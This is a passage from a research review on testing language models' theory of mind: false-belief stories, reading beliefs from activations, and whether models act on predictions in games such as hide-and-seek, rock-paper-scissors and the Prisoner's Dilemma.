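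*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that this problem can remain even with unlimited observations. The paper considers agents that choose whatever their internal model of the world predicts will work best. In one example, a medical AI has learned how two treatments affect patients with different blood pressures, and doctors want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two internal models can fit everything the AI has done so far and still lead it to choose different treatments for these patients. As with reward functions, observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of models that fit its behaviour, which is a reason to test recovered programs in changed versions of a game.

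Current models often get the right result with the wrong explanation. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation of the cause. RevengeBench does not grade explanations, and Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that different programs can behave almost identically on the recorded states. It would help to read the recovered code next to the original and to run both on states chosen to make them behave differently.

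The targets also suit this method unusually well. They are fixed programs written by language models, mostly a few hundred lines long or less, and they don't learn or hide their strategy. GPT-5 was one of the eight models that wrote programs for the tournament, so it may have had to recover some code written in its own style. The trained networks behind most reinforcement learning datasets may have no comparably short set of rules to find. The eight models also weren't expert players. Yang and colleagues found that the best of them lost every round against a program by a human expert. Repeating the test with trained networks and human-written programs would be useful.

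### Using the recovered code against the target

To test whether an imperfect reconstruction is still useful, Rahmani and colleagues asked five models to write programs that would beat the targets. Each model tried this with only the rules of the game, with the recovered code, and with the target's real code. All five won more often with the recovered code than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. The test covered only the five best-recovered targets in each of four games, so it doesn't show that a poor reconstruction would help.

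Weaker models gained more from having the code. GPT-5 already did well without code, and its results were similar in all three conditions. Rahmani and colleagues support this pattern with a negative correlation between a model's win rate without code and its gain. Part of that correlation is automatic because the gain is calculated by subtracting the win rate without code, so a model that happens to do badly without code will appear to gain more.

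A model that can read its opponent's code won't necessarily use it well. Yang and colleagues let three models read each other's programs in a game called Core War. GPT-5's win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points, although it looked at the opponent's code in 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. The three models were playing each other, so their win rates could not all rise.

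The gains in RevengeBench could also have a simpler explanation. The recovered code is a working program for the game, and a weak model may benefit from any working example, whether or not it describes the opponent. Giving the model code recovered from a different opponent would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the actual one.

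## Testing beliefs separately from behaviour

Two agents can make the same move because of different beliefs, so a program that reproduces their moves may not capture what either believes. A test of beliefs therefore needs separate questions about them and a reliable way to know the right answers.

### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, when they began testing whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who thinks only about where the marble is will say the box, while a child who keeps track of Sally's belief will say the basket. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because otherwise both children would give the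 same answer.

Researchers later gave such stories to language models and disagreed about the results, as Steele, Wen and Han (2026) recount in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*. Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that the models failed after small changes that would not trouble a person. If the box were transparent, Sally would see the marble as soon as she came back, but a model that had learned only the usual plot would still predict that she would look in the basket.

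Later tests found worse failures. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a study that used a program to search for difficult stories. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions about these stories correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B got none right. The paper also notes that adults sometimes fail altered versions of the test, so a failure doesn't necessarily set models apart from people.

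Passing a test is also ambiguous. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", which doesn't refer to beliefs, is enough to pass the Sally-Anne test.

Researchers responded with larger and more varied test sets. FANToM tests whether models can track who knows what in 256 conversations, and ToMBench has 2,860 four-option questions on various social tasks. Researchers also widened the range of models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier claims about language models in general often rested on a few closed ones, and examines 41 open-weight models instead. Steele and colleagues report that the larger models in that sample were more sensitive to what a character knows.

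### Where current models stand

Recent models do very well on simple belief stories. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a booklet of illustrated stories that psychologists use with children, and counted a story as solved only if a model answered every question about it correctly. Given only the text, GPT-5.4 solved 96% of the belief stories and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 98%, compared with 84% for people.

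Stories about beliefs about beliefs are harder. In one, Leo asks his mother for a toy car, then shouts that he would rather have the robot, but she doesn't hear him. The cars have sold out, so she buys the robot and tells Leo that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Explaining why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag requires working out that he doesn't know his mother missed his second request. GPT-5.4 solved 48% of these stories, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57% and people solved 25%. These figures are rough, because the models' percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 stories and Claude's score fell to 29% when it was also given the pictures.

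A question about what one person believes is *first-order*, a question about what one person thinks another believes is *second-order*, and so on. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many high-order questions are easier than they look. One of its examples is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched together as someone moved the cake, the answer is where it went. In Hi-ToM, an older test, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions required four separate events. For 85% of the 120, the official answer matched either the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location.

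You et al. wrote new stories in which every step of the question depends on a different event. They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% on first-order questions to 20.0% on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. With extended reasoning, the average on fourth-order questions was 60.5%.

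These questions may test record-keeping as much as understanding of minds. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories answered only 6.7% of the fourth-order questions correctly. The models did much better when they only had to list who had seen or heard what, and a program derived the answer from the list. With reasoning switched on, this method raised their fourth-order average to 83.2%.

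### Beliefs that researchers can compute

The answer key for a written story comes from its author or the author's software, and it is not always reliable. Hi-ToM has 600 questions, each released in two prompt formats, and You and colleagues found that the official answers to 138 of them differ between the formats.

Game environments allow a stricter test because the target agent can be a program that stores its beliefs as numbers. Suppose an opponent in a guessing game estimates how likely you are to choose left. It divides the number of times you have chosen left, plus one, by the number of rounds, plus two. If you have chosen left in six of eight rounds, its belief is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 70%. A researcher can read this number from the program's memory after every round and compare it with the evaluated model's answer, without having to judge what a character would probably think.

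Testing beliefs separately from behaviour only works with agents whose beliefs the researcher can determine. A trained network with a limited view and a memory may have something like beliefs, but they aren't labelled anywhere in the network. A researcher could calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same observations, but the network may have drawn a different conclusion, or none. The safest choice is a program that stores its beliefs explicitly and acts on them.

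### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, built such a test around repeated hide-and-seek. In each round, a seeker and a hider simultaneously choose between two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoff is the reverse. A language model plays one role and a program plays the other.

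Three of the programs have explicit beliefs. ToM0 estimates how often its opponent chooses each place. ToM1 allows for an opponent that learns in this way, and ToM2 allows for one that reasons like ToM1. Three simpler programs serve as controls. One chooses at random with a fixed bias, one learns which place brings more reward, and one repeats a choice that won and changes one that lost (*win-stay, lose-shift*).

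In every round, a program with beliefs gives two numbers to check answers against. Its *belief* is the probability it assigns to the language model choosing the first place. Its *action probability* is the chance that it will choose the first place itself. A hider that expects the seeker to choose the first place is more likely to choose the second, but its choices are partly random, so a single choice reveals little about its belief.

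In **live play**, the first of three designs, the model chooses its own moves for 50 rounds per match and is scored by its payoff. Against ToM2, the open model Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.5 points per match as seeker. Xie and colleagues then trained it on 9,600 recorded decisions, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move in that round. After training, it gained 2.3 points per match.

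After training, the model found its opponent in 52.3% of rounds, up from 36.5%. That is a big improvement, but tossing a coin would find the opponent in 50% of rounds, whatever the opponent believed. Over 20 matches, the average payoff from coin tosses has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a result of +2.3 is not clearly better than chance. Before training, the model must have been predictable enough for ToM2 to exploit, and training may have done little more than remove that pattern.

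High payoffs don't require knowledge of beliefs either. Another version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, earned 38.3 of a possible 50 points as seeker against the win-stay, lose-shift program, but only 1.0 against ToM2. The win-stay, lose-shift program has no beliefs, and its next choice follows from the result of the last round. Live play therefore measures whether a model plays well, by whatever means.

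In fixed-history tests, the second design, the model sees recorded rounds and reports probabilities. Xie and colleagues measure the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the program's. The baseline answers 50% every time.

| Model | What it reports | Model's error | Error of always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on best replies | Opponent's action probability | 0.131 | 0.052 |
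| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on best replies | Opponent's belief | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | Opponent's belief | 0.027 | 0.013 |

All three results are worse than the baseline. GPT-5.4's belief reports are typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for always answering 50%.

The Qwen rows come from a version that learned to write down the opponent's likely strategy and next move before acting, but the rise from −13.5 to +2.3 comes from a version that learned to give only its action. The version in the table also improved in live play in both roles, so it is still fair to say that it played better without reporting its beliefs accurately. However, its reports cover only six matches of ten rounds each.

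GPT-5.4's errors could have had two innocent explanations, the first being that the arithmetic was too hard. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact rules and letting it carry its own calculations forward from round to round. It got the action probability right to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 decisions, and both misses came from a run that ended early.

The other explanation is that the recorded rounds contained too little evidence. To check, Xie and colleagues trained a separate predictor on other matches and gave it the same rounds that GPT-5.4 had seen. Its error in forecasting the opponent's action was 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, so the rounds did contain useful evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the predictor had already learned how these opponents tend to behave.

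Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's belief as well as forecast its action didn't reliably improve the forecast. The forecast error was 0.059 with the belief report and 0.064 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

**Supplying hidden information.** The third design gives the model information it would normally have to infer. In 54 decisions from six matches, GPT-5.4 received either its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief or the true value, then made a forecast and chose an action. It chose the best action 66.7% of the time with its own estimate and 96.3% of the time with the true value, which also reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015.

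Everything else in these decisions was the same, so the comparison isolates the value of a correct belief. It shows that GPT-5.4 can use such a belief, and that its own estimates limited its performance. It can't show that GPT-5.4 would infer the belief unaided. Using the belief is fairly easy here, since a hider that expects the seeker on the left will probably go right.

A number in the prompt might help just by drawing attention to the opponent's point of view, so Xie and colleagues also supplied beliefs taken from other matches. They compared the results by *regret*, the expected payoff a player gives up by not choosing the best action. For example, if the hider goes left with 70% probability, a seeker expects +0.4 from looking left and −0.4 from looking right, so looking right has a regret of 0.8. GPT-5.4's average regret was about 0.30 lower with the true beliefs than with beliefs from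 other matches, so the specific number mattered.

This control can also show when a belief affects a model's behaviour without helping the model. Swapping the true belief for one from another match changed about 10% of the actions of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by reinforcement learning, but the true belief gave no clear advantage in forecasting.

Researchers can also describe the opponent in the prompt. Xie and colleagues did this, including the opponent's type and settings, when they trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on opponents' action probabilities. The model's forecast error on new matches was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. The model had learned to forecast opponents described to it, but was much worse at working out from the history which kind it faced. Further training with the description left out of half the examples reduced the error without a description by about a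 third, compared with the same amount of training with it always present. Forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for ToM0.

The same diagnostic would work in a grid world where the target agent sees only part of the map. If a model predicts the agent badly, a researcher can tell the model what the agent has seen, and then what the agent believes. The step that improves the predictions indicates what the model could not work out alone.

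The evidence from hide-and-seek is narrow. The experiment with supplied beliefs used six matches, and GPT-5.4's belief reports came from 24. Most training results come from a single run. All the opponents with beliefs belong to one family of programs, whose beliefs are exact numbers and may not resemble those of people or trained networks.

Having only two actions also hides differences between models. A seeker should look left whether the chance of finding the hider there is 51% or 99%, so a poor forecast can still lead to the best choice. Xie and colleagues recommend tasks in which tracking beliefs and following a simple habit lead to different actions.

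A model could report the present belief correctly and still not know enough to follow how it changes. ToM2, for example, stores 37 numbers, and the reported belief is only one number derived from them. Xie and colleagues constructed cases in which two states of a program give the same belief now but different beliefs after the next round.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Researchers can use simple classifiers to look for beliefs in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and then alter those numbers to see whether its answers change.

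In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with two small models. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

For each attention head, a small component that moves information between words, Zhu and colleagues trained one classifier to tell whether the statement was true and another to tell whether Noor believed it. In Mistral-7B, the classifiers for many heads could tell whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, most did no better than chance, but some in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

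They then pushed the activations in the direction that the classifiers associated with false statements that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy when the character's belief was true fell from 95% to 85%. It answered both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%. Pushing in a random direction made almost no difference.

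The second model, DeepSeek-7B, shows why the two versions need to be scored together. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention had mostly made the model more likely to answer that the character was wrong.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a follow-up to this work in which larger models and those trained to follow instructions had more reliable representations of beliefs. The representations of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt, while those of the true situation were fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied similar classifiers to models that process video, using a two-dimensional grid world, which is closer to reinforcement learning than a story is.

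Other researchers have traced how a model arrives at its answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a story in which characters fill containers with beer and then coffee, and asked a question about a character's belief to which the right answer is coffee. They then copied in activations from another story, where the right answer is tea, the first drink to appear. The model answered tea when the activations came from a late layer, and beer, the first drink in the original story, when they came from a middle layer.

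Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, so the copied activations can't have contained the answer itself. They evidently pointed to the first drink mentioned, and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story. This result is stronger evidence than a successful classifier, because Prakash and colleagues predicted the odd answer from their account of the mechanism.

The mechanism may not be specific to minds. A photograph taken before a food truck moved still shows it in its old spot, much as a person who missed the move still expects it there. Sahin and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B handle outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and copied variables in code that keep their old values. Changing the model's activations along a direction learned from photographs shifted its answers about beliefs slightly more than using a direction learned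 from beliefs did.

A general way of handling outdated information may be enough to predict an agent, so a test meant to support claims specifically about beliefs should include questions about outdated maps or photographs as a control.

When told that Anna thinks a red cup is blue, the models that Steele and colleagues studied appear to store the colour in a form that doesn't mark it as a belief or a fact. A separate mechanism selects which colour to report. Replacing the stored colour changed answers about reality roughly as much as answers about belief. A classifier that recovers "blue" has therefore not necessarily found a representation of Anna's belief.

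### Why a model may not use readable information

The activations depend on everything in the prompt, so they can contain much information that does not affect the answer. For example, classifiers could decode the character's belief from Mistral-7B's activations, but when Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations only in the direction associated with that belief, accuracy on false-belief questions stayed at about 30%.

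In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used games to compare the information in language models' activations with what the models report. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the model has to infer the fixed probabilities behind its opponent's choices. Simple linear models, including classifiers, estimated hidden information from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These estimates were more accurate than the language models' own reports for four of the five kinds of hidden information tested, including the opponent's strategy and an opponent's card in a simplified poker game.

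The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the two-action games, choosing the best reply to the estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama's payoffs were only about a third of the way from random to optimal. Shifting the activations towards a different opponent's strategy moved the models' choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the poker game, gpt-oss stayed close to chance. These results fit the gap Okcu and colleagues found in text-based grid worlds.

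The opponent's strategy is close to the share of rounds in which the opponent chose each action, which can be counted from the game history. Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history, and it did nearly as well as the one trained on activations. The predictor trained on activations could therefore have been doing the counting itself, so its success doesn't show that the models represented the opponent's strategy but didn't use it. For hidden information that requires more than counting, such as the strategies that would be optimal for both players, the predictor trained on the raw history was close to chance, so the language model must have done some of the computation.

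Writing the estimates into the prompt strongly affected the models' actions but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4, by contrast, chose much better in hide-and-seek when it received true beliefs. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Sobotka and colleagues used smaller models and supplied estimates that could be wrong, and the best reply in their games depends on a payoff table that changes from game to game.

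To claim that a model uses a belief, researchers need to change the model's internal representation of that belief and check that its answers change as predicted. A random change of the same size should not have that effect, and accuracy on true beliefs should not collapse. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5.4, but they can supply true and false beliefs in the prompt. This tests whether a model can use a belief, but not whether it forms one.

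## Testing whether a model acts on what it predicts

Reading a model's activations can show that it has information about another agent, but not that it will use that information. To find out, researchers need a test in which the model has to act and its reward depends on what the other agent does. Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models broken because they don't test this. We can usually assume that a person who predicts what a friend will do takes the prediction into account when acting, but researchers have to check whether a language model does.

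### Literal and functional theory of mind

*Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict or report another agent's behaviour or mental states when asked. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt one's own actions to another agent. Riemer and colleagues define a measure for each. Over T steps with a partner, the first is

literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

where a₁ to a_T are the partner's real actions and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ picks out the aspect of behaviour to compare, such as the actions themselves or the intentions behind them, and D measures the distance between the two. In their experiments, the loss is just the percentage of wrong predictions.

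The second measure is

functional regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

where r_t is the model's reward at step t and r*_t is the reward of the best possible policy against this particular partner.

Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who makes the best response to each of the model's predictions, as if it were correct. If this player's regret is low and the model's own regret is high, the predictions were good enough to play well, but the model didn't use them.

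Regret measures only the outcome. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) instead defines functional theory of mind as behaviour consistent with three steps: having a model of what others know and want, updating it from observations, and using it to decide. That definition is closer to what most people mean by the term, but harder to turn into a score.

### Rock, paper, scissors against a one-move opponent

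In Riemer and colleagues' main example, a language model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best policy earns 1 point per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
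| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Choosing at random earns 0 points on average, which is a regret of 1. Llama 2 70B did hardly better, although it usually predicted the opponent's move correctly. Acting on its predictions would have given a regret of about 0.05, because 3.2% of them were wrong. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who wrongly expects paper will play scissors and lose, for a regret of 2, and one who wrongly expects scissors will play rock and tie, for a regret of 1. That averages 1.5 per mistake, and 3.2% of 1.5 is 0.048.

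The table-based learner is a small program that stores an estimated value for each move, given what both players did in the last round, and tries moves whose value it hasn't yet learned. It isn't given the payoffs. It also makes predictions by counting, but it doesn't need them to play, so its low regret comes from trial and error.

Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's moves slightly less accurately than simply repeating the opponent's last move, which would be right in at least 99 of 100 rounds. The models also made these predictions by continuing a written record of the game, a task that suits systems trained to continue text. When Riemer and colleagues instead posed the prediction as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they asked it to reason step by step first, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing. With step-by-step reasoning, Mixtral's own play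 (a regret of 0.65) was better than following its predictions would have been (1.00). The prompt therefore affects both the size of the gap between prediction and play and which of the two is better.

Playing at random can also be defended, because choosing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of this game, so no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this can make sense among expert AI players, but point out that language models mostly deal with people and programs that don't play optimally. Guarding against exploitation seems to have little benefit when the opponent has played only rock for 50 rounds.

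### Whether a game calls for adaptation

An action test is useful only if different partners call for different actions. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring this by drawing two partners at random, working out the best response to the first, using it against the second, and calculating the average regret per step. If the regret is zero, a player can ignore its partner and lose nothing.

In rock, paper, scissors with opponents that each always play the same move, paper is the best response to rock. Compared with the best response to each opponent, paper scores the same against rock, 1 point less against paper (a tie instead of a win) and 2 points less against scissors (a loss instead of a win). The result is the average of these differences, which is 1.

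The same calculation works for the other two games in the study. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players score only when they choose the same option, but each scores more on a different one. The model gets 10 points when both choose its higher-scoring option and 7 when both choose the partner's. With partners that never change their choice, the measure is (0 + 0 + 7 + 10)/4 = 4.25, so adapting matters a great deal.

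In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 against a partner that cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 against one that defects. Defecting is the best response to any partner that always makes the same move, so the measure is zero. Regret in this version of the game therefore doesn't measure whether a model has understood its partner. A model that keeps cooperating might be confused, or it might want its partner to do well.

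### Attempts to close the gap

Riemer and colleagues tried many ways of prompting the stronger Llama 3 70B. The table shows its regret per round with one-move partners.

| Prompt | Rock, paper, scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| The same, with three worked examples | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
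| Model's own prediction added | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Partner's actual next move added | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| Next move, plus a reminder to maximise points | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| *Table-based learner, for comparison* | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

No prompt was effective in all three games, and the worked examples that helped most in two of them did the most harm in the third. The most informative rows are those in which the prompt tells the model the partner's next move, because poor play there can't come from a failure to model the partner. Riemer and colleagues attribute the poor play to trouble with long prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing either the history or the payoffs from the last of these prompts cut the regret from 0.77 to less than 0.25.

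A model can also act well while predicting badly. The one tested model that was trained to reason at length, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a regret of only 0.07 in rock, paper, scissors, slightly better than the table-based learner. But it correctly predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves. If it had followed those predictions, its regret would have been 0.54 per round.

That success didn't carry over to a partner that reacts. Against an opponent that always plays whatever would have beaten the model's previous move, the model's regret was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the table-based learner. The paper also lists a regret of 4.79 in the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, a partner that copies the model's previous move. That figure is probably an error, since with the published payoffs the model can't lose much more than 3 points per round against tit-for-tat,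 whatever moves it makes.

### Newer evidence from repeated games

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a 14-billion-parameter relative of the same reasoning model through 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each 30 rounds long. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured which type of opponent it thought it was facing and which move it was leaning towards. These are the results at the end of its reasoning:

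| Opponent | Best move | Opponent identified | Probability of best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 96% | 94% |
| Random | Defect | 26% | 87% |
| Grim (defects forever once the model has defected) | Cooperate, but defect once it has turned | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 51% | 35% |

The model rarely identified the random opponent but still played well against it, because it tended to defect when uncertain, and defecting is the best move against random play. Its high score against the grim opponent is misleading for a similar reason. The first defection is the serious mistake, but defecting is correct in every round after it, so the share of best moves mostly hides that mistake. Regret over the whole game would count it properly.

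Knowing the opponent really matters only against tit-for-tat, where reasoning made the model's play worse. Before any reasoning, the model gave the best move a probability of 71%, twice what it gave after reasoning. In 95% of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong opponent, it had earlier identified the right one. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects, so not all of these mistakes were errors of inference. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that changes in the model's belief about its opponent predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse, which is consistent with the model acting on its beliefs, at least in this game.

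*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents will eventually approach the best response if they update their beliefs about an opponent's strategy by Bayes' rule and respond to a strategy drawn from those beliefs. This may take a long time, though, and language models may not update their beliefs this way. Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in language models' internal beliefs with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. In their two-action games, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10.

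### The same situations as questions and as actions

Comparing a prediction score from one benchmark with an action score from another is risky, because the tasks differ in many ways. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, built pairs of tasks instead. In the action version, a model has to bring about certain beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, it might have to make Liam think that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. In the question version, the model reads a story in which this has already happened and answers questions about who believes what. These are the results for the 440 pairs that involve false beliefs:

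| Model | Passed both | Questions only | Action only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

The first three models passed more than 80% of the question versions but only 34% to 48% of the action versions. GPT-5 passed 77% of the question versions and 80% of the action versions, but often on different items. It passed 73% of the action versions when it had failed the matching question and 82% when it had passed it, so passing a question was a poor predictor of passing the matching action version.

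Slater and colleagues can't say why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks that resemble an agent's work. Another possible explanation is that the action version lets a model choose the simplest way to produce a belief, while the question version makes it follow a story that someone else wrote. The characters also always go where the model sends them, which real people wouldn't.

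### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a game in which the right action depends on who knows what. Four players in two teams watch people put objects into containers, move them around, and leave or enter the room. At the end of each scenario, one player must name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the evaluated model can ask another player what is in a container, tell another player, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

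Suppose the model's teammate sees an apple go into the bag and leaves, and an opponent then swaps the apple for a ball. If the teammate has to answer what is in the bag, the model should tell the teammate about the swap. If nobody touched the apple, the teammate will answer correctly anyway, so the model should pass. If an opponent has to answer, the model should pass or lie.

Ackerman tested 28 models on 26 such scenarios, running each scenario ten times with different objects. Every model released before mid-2025 failed when it had to answer at once. When models could reason first, even older ones did well at judging what others knew, and the best recent ones were close to perfect on every task. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance after leaving the room, including the recent ones that matched people at judging what others know. The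 human comparison is rough because it used ten people recruited through Slack channels on AI alignment.

In one of two control experiments designed to find the cause, Ackerman replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed. Seven of the more capable models, answering without reasoning, improved on average on every task, although one of them, DeepSeek V3.1, got worse at judging its own knowledge. A model that always gave the same one of the two plausible answers would score 50%.

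| What the model has to judge | Story | List |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53% | 92% |
| Whether its teammate knows | 89% | 98% |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
| Whether the player is a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

Most of these models evidently understood the rules and could choose an action once they had the facts. The list made no consistent difference to six of the seven weakest models, so turning knowledge into the right action is a separate skill.

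In the other control, Ackerman kept the stories but asked about beliefs directly. The capable models correctly named the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. This figure and the 64% in the table come largely from different cases, so the gap between them is weak evidence that the models failed to use what they knew. The question covered only scenarios in which the belief was false, and the typical mistake in the game was to tell a teammate something when the teammate's belief was already true.

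The scoring of self-knowledge is debatable too. A model that has left the room is supposed to ask its teammate, which nets it half a point. If it passes and answers from memory, it earns a full point whenever nobody has moved the object. Passing therefore has the higher expected score if the object is more likely than not to be where it was, and the rules don't specify how often objects move. But when Ackerman asked the models directly whether they knew the contents for certain, they were right only 61.5% of the time, so the weakness doesn't seem to come only from models taking a chance on the higher score.

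### Choosing the same word without talking

In these games the partner is either a fixed program or a character in a story. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) instead had two language models play with each other. Their Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by choosing what they expect others to find obvious.

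Each player has a profession, and both see the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same one. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected answer depends on what the players know about each other:

- **Both know both professions.** They should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- **Only the tailor knows both.** The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor should give way and choose "scalpel".
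- **Neither knows the other's profession.** They should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Fourteen models each played 90 games, one for each combination of ten pairs of professions, three knowledge conditions and three prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word in nearly 100% of games in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games in the second condition, and usually failed because the better-informed player didn't give way. In the third, most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt to consider the other player's knowledge and close to zero without it.

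Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time, so the weaker models did show some skill. But each combination of condition and prompt has only ten games, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%.

A bigger concern is that every model played with an identical copy of itself. Two copies share the same habits, so they can agree without modelling each other. If a model always chose "bicycle", for example, its copies would win every game in the third condition. No single word would work in all three conditions, so Gemini's results in the first two are hard to explain this way. Low scores are also more convincing than high ones here, because most models failed even with a copy of themselves. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models in future. Pairing each model with a program that follows a known rule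 would be better still, because the right choice would then be clear.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had another advantage because it also wrote the word lists. The expected answers therefore reflect its own choices of which word suits both a tailor and a surgeon, and nobody has yet tested people on the task. The expected answer in the third condition is especially questionable. A surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might guess that the other player is a tailor and choose "stitches", and a tailor who sees "scalpel" might guess that the other player is a surgeon and also choose "stitches". They would win, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as accidental.

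They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro sort the errors in the models' written reasoning. Many failures came from mistakes about what each player knew, but in many others the model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word. Only a test that requires an action would catch this second kind of failure.

### Why a model may act badly on a good prediction

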